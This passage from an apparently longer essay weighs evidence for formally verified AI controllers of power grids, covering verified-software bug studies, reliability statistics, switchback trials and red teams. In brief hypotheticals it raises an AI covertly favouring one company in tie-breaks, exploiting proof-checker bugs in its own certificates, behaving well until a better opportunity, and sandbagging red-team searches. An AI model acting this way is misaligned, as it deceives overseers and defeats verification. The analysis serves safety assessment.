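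It also assumes that the AI has no preferences among equally good outputs. In the earlier example, two stations offer power at £40 per megawatt-hour, so every split of 100 megawatts between them costs the same. An AI that always chose the same station would send its owner all of the £4,000 an hour, or about £35 million a year, that an even split would share between the two. Customers would pay the same, and every dispatch would pass the verifier. The favoured owner could use the money to expand, while the other station might close. Ordinary software can have a similar bias by accident, but an AI with aims of its own could choose which company to favour. A fixed rule for splitting ties removes this particular influence and is one of the simplest precautions available.

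Ordinary policy is the best answer to strategic bidding. Ofgem could stop SSE with a rule, records of its bids and the power to impose a penalty, without modeling every trader's mind. Policy has been much slower with the hourly schedules. Eight years after the first joint study, ENTSO-E was still listing possible solutions. A verified controller that spread quickly could change a market before regulators had finished consulting. If utilities and regulators lose the people who understand the grid, as Ammann's question implies they might, ordinary policy will weaken just when supporters need to rely on it.

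### What limited deployment periods can do

Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a controller to run only for a fixed period before it has to pass verification again. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the best length depends on the context, because shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to produce the next one.

Certificates that last for a fixed period suit slow changes, as long as engineers update the world model at each renewal. Suppose that every five minutes a dispatch policy moves factories' habits 0.01 per cent of the remaining distance to where they will settle. The habits then move about 3 per cent of the way in a day and 58 per cent in a month, so a certificate renewed every day on last month's model would give little assurance. Engineers can also use each renewal to measure k again, look for new bidding patterns and check whether the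 utility still has the reserves that the proof assumed.

A daily renewal can't stop a loop that grows sixfold in 100 minutes. To stop it, engineers need a limit on k inside the proof, or a monitor that detects the oscillation and switches customers to a fixed price.

Letting a certificate expire also works only if the old system is still available. If a utility has dismissed half its dispatchers and closed its spare plants, refusing to renew the AI's certificate could endanger the grid more than renewing it would. The regulator would then face strong pressure to approve a weak proof. It could avoid this by requiring the utility to run the grid without the AI for a few days each year, and by refusing any cut in reserves that would make such a test unsafe. Chip layouts have no equivalent test. When a layout's certificate expires, the chips remain in their data centres, and the AI models trained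 on them remain in use.

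## What evidence could settle the size of the influence

A proof can't supply d, so the evidence has to come from systems that people have built, run and attacked. Formally verified software has one of the longest such records.

### What broke in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems. Each system keeps data consistent across several computers, which is hard to program correctly. The proofs covered the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, and none of the 16 bugs they found were there. Eleven were in or around the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

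Some of the 11 involved omitted variables in the strict sense. One server could run out of stack memory, which its proof did not track, and crash. Another system's proof assumed a reliable network, but the software sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so clients could read outdated data.

The other five bugs weakened the proofs. One specification did not require each request to take effect only once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. A build tool for the same system did not detect prover crashes, so it could accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

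The study also gives good evidence that verification works. In a year of bug reports on four widely used unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2 per cent of the 555 bugs in their sample, and 390 of the others were in storage and management tools. A proof of the protocol would therefore remove bugs that skilled programmers keep introducing, but would leave most of the reported ones.

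Tests of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output matches the source program, had given a similar result in 2011. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares how different compilers translate them, exposed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware, which, for example, put no limit on the size of a number that one processor instruction could hold. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith had found no program that the latest version of CompCert translated wrongly.

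*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) surveys the places where an error could still produce wrong code, from the models of the source and target languages to the way the compiler calls external algorithms.

Unlike random programs, attackers search for weak points. The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber-Military Systems programme (HACMS), which worked on quadcopters, helicopters and cars. At the start, a team of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, found serious weaknesses in all of them and took over a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software using formal methods. The hackers had another six weeks and all the source code, but they could not break in again.

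In the next phase, the researchers gave the hackers administrator access to one part of the quadcopter's computer, which the seL4 microkernel separated from the flight software. In one test, the hackers attacked from there during a flight. They destroyed the camera application but could not disturb the flight or get out of their part of the computer.

This is probably the best evidence that a proof can withstand selection pressure. But Fisher and colleagues explain that the programme assumed correct hardware, an assumption that Rowhammer breaks, and excluded attacks that needed physical access. The proof that the quadcopter would act on valid commands applied only to commands that reached it, so it did not cover radio jamming.

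The company Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its library libcrux, but Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography company, claimed to have found three. It reported two in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and one in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its claims need independent confirmation.

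*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager about whether a false proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker, will survive review by both people and AI within a year. A soundness bug makes a checker accept a proof of something false. One researcher had used such a bug to "prove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, but everyone who reviewed the proof could spot the trick, as could an AI model. An AI that writes its own certificates could look for such bugs, so a checker's error rate on honest proofs may underestimate its error rate on that AI's certificates.

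### From software to physical systems

This record suggests that engineers can make p very small in the bound p + d, and that wrong assumptions account for most of the remaining risk. It doesn't give a value of d for a grid, and software is a favourable case.

The faulty connecting code and tools typically ran to only a few hundred lines, so someone could read and test all of them. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at these parts, and their tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A grid model's connections to the rest of the world, by contrast, include every relay, rooftop solar panel and large customer, and many of them belong to someone else.

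The other reason is that software verification provides a second check. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail only if programmers make a mistake and an error in the specification or verifier hides it. If programmers make a given mistake 10 per cent of the time and verification independently misses it 1 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 0.1 per cent. An omitted variable in a grid model can cause a failure without a matching mistake elsewhere. The dip counters in Virginia's data centres were enough to surprise the operators even though all the utility equipment worked as designed.

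### Years without a failure

A long record of AI-run grids without a serious failure would be the most direct evidence. If the yearly chance of failure is q, the chance of n years without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for q gives the upper limit on the yearly risk at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n for large n.

| Failure-free grid-years | 95% upper limit on the yearly risk | Chance of at least one failure if the true yearly risk is 1% |
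|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Over 99.9% |

Showing that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free grid-years, or 50 years on 60 grids. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 grid-years. Counting five-minute steps gives a larger sample but doesn't shorten the test, because demonstrating the ε of one in 105 million calculated earlier takes about 315 million error-free steps, which is the same 3,000 grid-years.

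Sixty grids count as 60 separate samples only if their failures are independent. If they all share a world model that handles extreme heat badly, the first severe heatwave could affect many of them at once. In that case, 50 mild years on 60 grids would provide little more evidence than 50 mild years on one.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, made the general argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft engineers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation on one machine. Butler and Finelli also showed that engineers can't avoid the problem by running several separately written programs and assuming they fail independently, because no feasible experiment could confirm that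 assumption at such low failure rates.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a system has run without failure for some period, such as ten years, someone with almost no prior information can be only about 50 per cent confident that it will run without failure for another period of the same length.

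Tests that find no errors also can't always distinguish a verified system from a good unverified one. In a later Csmith experiment, CompCert and two unverified compilers with their optimisers turned off each translated a million random programs without a detectable error. The main practical reason to prefer CompCert was that it produced faster code than the other two did in that mode.

Prior evidence can shorten the test considerably. For example, engineers might be 90 per cent confident, from the physics and from similar controllers, that the yearly risk is 0.05 per cent. They might allow a 10 per cent chance that they have missed something and the risk is 5 per cent. Their average estimate is then 0.55 per cent. After 30 failure-free years, the chance that they missed something falls to about 2.4 per cent, and the average to about 0.17 per cent. The average falls below 0.1 per cent after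 about 47 years instead of 3,000. Engineers who began with only 50 per cent confidence would need about 90 years.

Most of that saving comes from assuming that any hidden risk would be large. A hidden risk of 0.3 per cent a year would have only a 13 per cent chance of causing a failure in 47 years. Littlewood and Strigini's argument applies again, because a short test can support a very low failure rate only if engineers already had good reason to expect one.

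Near misses accumulate faster than blackouts. If one severe frequency dip in 100 leads to a blackout, keeping the blackout risk below 0.1 per cent a year means having fewer than one such dip every ten years. About 30 years without a dip would show that. However, the one-in-100 figure would come from data on the old controller, and an AI that runs lines closer to their limits might raise it.

AI systems also change much faster than evidence from these tests accumulates. Supporters could reply that the record should carry over when a utility replaces the AI, because the guarantee comes from the verifier and the world model. This is reasonable if each new AI picks similar outputs, but a stronger AI may find verified outputs that earlier ones never tried. The record would also be weak evidence about an AI that deliberately behaved well until it had a better opportunity.

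Chip makers collect evidence faster, but only about one layout at a time. Three million chips without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in a million. But the chips are copies of one design, so they provide almost no evidence about the next layout the AI produces.

### Logs of predictions and observations

Logs that compare the model's predictions with sensor readings add evidence every five minutes, but they can't settle the question alone. Even if every reading fell inside the predicted range for a year, or 105,120 steps, ε could still be as high as about one in 35,000. At that rate, the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula gives only a 5 per cent chance of a year without a model error.

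The size of the gaps between predictions and measurements is more useful. If the predicted range for a line extends 10 megawatts on each side and the largest gap in a year was 4, the physical model's margin is probably wide enough. If gaps of 9 megawatts occur every month, a larger one is likely. Results like these could change critics' minds about physical effects, since they would show how the model's errors compare with the margins. But logs miss anything without a sensor, such as a hospital's untested generator.

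Logs also don't show what would happen under choices nobody made. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from reasoning about what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A grid model might learn from logs that high prices go with heavy demand, because both rise on hot days. It could predict demand well for years and still be wrong about how customers respond when a controller raises the price on a mild day.

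Engineers could first run the AI in shadow mode, where it calculates dispatches but the old controller still runs the grid. This shows how often the AI would have left the range of familiar outputs. It doesn't show how operators, customers or neighbouring grids would have reacted, because nobody saw the AI's outputs.

### A trial that alternates controllers

A utility could measure those reactions by switching between the AI and the old controller at random and comparing the periods. Online marketplaces run similar experiments, called switchback trials, when price changes affect everyone in a city at once.

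A trial on a regional grid might last 52 weeks, in 26 pairs. A coin toss would assign one week of each pair to the AI and the other to the old controller, so that both met similar weather and demand. Both controllers' outputs would have to pass the same verifier, and the old controller would take over in an emergency. The analysis would leave out the first day of each week, when the grid and its customers were still adjusting. Traders and neighbouring operators would not know the schedule in advance, although they might work out which controller was running.

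| Outcome measure | Channel | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Flows and voltages outside the predicted range | Physical | Grid sensors |
| Overrides, late starts and muted alarms | Operator | Control-room records |
| Size and speed of demand changes after a price change | Market | Meters and market prices |
| Generators' bids near full lines | Market | Market records |
| Unplanned flows to neighbouring grids, and their use of reserves | All | Neighbouring operators |

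A year-long trial could detect moderate effects on some of these measures. If operators override about 20 recommendations a week and the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the trial would probably detect a change of about 3.5 a week. If weather-corrected evening demand near one line varies by 10 megawatts from week to week, the trial could estimate the average change to within about 5 megawatts.

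It would not measure the risk of a blackout. If blackouts happen once in ten years, the expected number during each controller's 26 weeks is 0.05. A steady change of 2 megawatts would be harmless, but the same average could also come from no change on most days and a large one on an evening during a heatwave.

The trial would also understate slow effects. In the earlier example, a dispatch policy moves factories' habits 0.01 per cent of the remaining distance every five minutes. With weekly switching, habits in the AI's weeks would differ from those in the other weeks by only about a tenth of the eventual effect. Monthly switching would reveal more of the effect, but there would be only 12 periods to compare.

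The trial would miss almost all institutional effects. A utility's board doesn't make decisions such as closing backup plants week by week, according to whether the AI is running. The trial also prevents the changes it would need to measure, because it requires the utility to keep its old controller, experienced dispatchers and reserves. The same regulator sees both halves of the experiment, so there is no separate regulator for comparison.

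Researchers could study institutions by having a dozen utilities adopt the AI in random order over several years, and recording their staffing, reserves and drills done without the AI. With so few utilities, researchers would detect only large changes, and a single national regulator would still affect all the utilities.

### Red teams with verified outputs only

The HACMS hackers were trying to break software. A red team for a grid controller would have the narrower task of changing one chosen omitted variable using only outputs that the verifier accepts.

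The organisers might choose to measure the temperature of a transformer whose cooling the world model leaves out. They would give the red team the model, the verifier and a powerful AI, and let the team submit dispatches to a small physical test grid. They would also submit verified dispatches picked at random. If the largest temperature rise was 4 degrees from the random dispatches and 15 degrees from the red team's, selection would have added 11 degrees. Engineers could then compare the 15-degree rise with the rise that would damage the transformer.

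This test measures the influence of an AI that is looking for a weak point, which ordinary operation can't show. A physical test grid matters because a simulator contains only the effects that somebody programmed into it. If a red team had tried in 2011 to change a bit of memory by reading other bits, it might have discovered Rowhammer years before attackers used it.

A red team's success is much more convincing than its failure. Failure may mean that the influence is small, that the team was not skilled enough or that the organisers chose the wrong variable. An AI doing the search might also hold back on purpose, so human experts should work on some of the same tasks.

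Tests with planted effects could show how well engineers list possible effects. Organisers would build unusual components into a test grid, such as a relay that counts voltage dips, and ask modellers who hadn't built the grid to write a sound model of it. If the modellers missed 3 of 20 planted effects, it would be hard to believe that their model of a national grid included every effect.

Two independent teams could also list the effects that a model omits, and the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate how many effects both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one team finds 20 effects, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams found 25 different effects, so about 5 were missed by both. The true number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same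 things.

### How strong an unseen path would have to be

Engineers can sometimes rule out harm from an unseen path of influence without knowing whether it exists. For example, if a power line is rated at 500 megawatts and carries at most 460 in the verified plan, the path would have to add more than 40 megawatts to overload the line before the next dispatch. If the batteries, car chargers and factories that could respond to prices can shift only 25 megawatts in total, they can't overload the line, however their owners behave. If they can shift 60, an overload is possible, and a trial would have to measure how much they actually shift.

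The same calculation works for the price loop described earlier. Engineers would only need evidence that k stays below the value at which the dispatch becomes unsafe, which is easier to provide than an exact value of k.

Bounds like these could persuade critics because they don't depend on a model of human psychology. But they can miss combinations. Three paths that each add 15 megawatts would be harmless separately but would add 45 megawatts together. Engineers also have to know what a path could act on, though not how, so they can't calculate a bound for a surprise like Rowhammer.

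When epidemiologists can't run a trial, they use a related calculation that could also help with slow effects. Suppose that utilities using AI controllers have 30 per cent fewer disturbances than others, but that this may be because better-managed utilities adopted AI first. For good management to explain the whole difference, it would have to be linked to both AI adoption and fewer disturbances by a factor of about 2.2 each, or by a larger factor on one side if the other link is weaker. Researchers can then judge whether links that strong are plausible.

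### A bet about a lock

Supporters of provable safety had proposed using formal methods to design a mechanical lock that nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered a bet on this physical test, and one of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted in 2024. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000. Leaving aside a draw, he should expect to gain only if his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent, while his opponent needs a chance of just over 9 per cent.

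Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't cover mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three matching locks. Otherwise, experts may study the design, which must allow at least a thousand different keys, and have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one of the locks. He wins if they succeed, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail. If it isn't clear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible attempt takes place, each bettor gives half of their stake to charity.

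We know of no announced design for such a lock, and the first deadline has not passed. Hatfield-Dodds may therefore win because nobody built one. That would be evidence about how hard or attractive the project is, but would not test the size of the unmodelled influence. He would have much better evidence if experts picked such a lock by using something missing from its proof.

Even "picking" was hard to define. A commenter asked whether a custom device that opened the lock in a surprising way would count. Another replied that any definition would have gaps and suggested leaving the decision to a trusted arbiter. The two sides agreed to settle disputes that way. Defining "harm" would raise the same problem for a verified power grid, where an arbiter could rule on a blackout but not undo it.

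If the lock survives, critics should concede that a formal model can cover the physics of a small device well enough to defeat experts. But a lock has no control room, market price or regulator, so the result wouldn't reduce their concerns about those channels.

### Results from an ARIA grid project

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries expected to join Britain's grid over the next decade. The project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn together by trial and error. Grid operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. The researchers plan to write a set of test problems, build a software platform for training and testing controllers, and then extend it to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow.

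The project's two listed outputs from 2026 concern control methods. One presents a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits and under uncertainty. The other shows how data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency by limiting their processors' power use. PSAL Oxford lists no field trial or result from a gatekeeper, so the project has not yet provided evidence about d.

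The data-centre work could still reduce d indirectly. In Virginia, the response of data centres was an omitted variable. A data centre that adjusts its power by agreement with the grid operator becomes an actuator, which the world model has to include. The test problems would also be convenient for checking whether a verified controller still works when variables are deliberately left out of the world model.

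### Results that should count against each side

The lock bet is unusual because both sides agreed in advance on what would settle it. A grid trial would need similar terms, including a list of harms, a margin for each outcome measure and a date.

For supporters, the worst result would be a red team that used only verified outputs to break the specification on a test grid after supporters had approved the model. They could repair the model and try again, but if new teams kept succeeding, they should raise their estimate of d instead of assuming each failure was the last. They should also count it against their view if readings leave the predicted range more often in weeks when the AI is in control than in weeks when the old controller is, because that would suggest that the AI's choices make the model less reliable. And if engineers have to widen the model after each surprise until ordinary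 dispatches no longer pass, Hatfield-Dodds would be right that useful sound overapproximations are not feasible there.

Critics should accept that the influence is more likely to be negligible if skilled red teams with full access do no better than random outputs, and if a year-long trial finds that changes in overrides, prices and flows to neighbours are all far too small to cause harm. Some other variable could still matter, but that is true of every controller, including the one already running the grid, so critics would need some reason to think that the AI makes this risk worse.

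The effect on institutions would take years to measure. Utilities that adopt verified controllers could publish their reserves, the number of trained dispatchers and the results of days spent running without the AI, starting before adoption to provide a baseline. If these measures held steady for ten years while the AI took on more of the work, critics would have to lower their estimate of the institutional effect. If they fell until a regulator could no longer safely refuse to renew a controller's certificate, supporters could no longer claim that the effect is slow enough for ordinary policy to manage.
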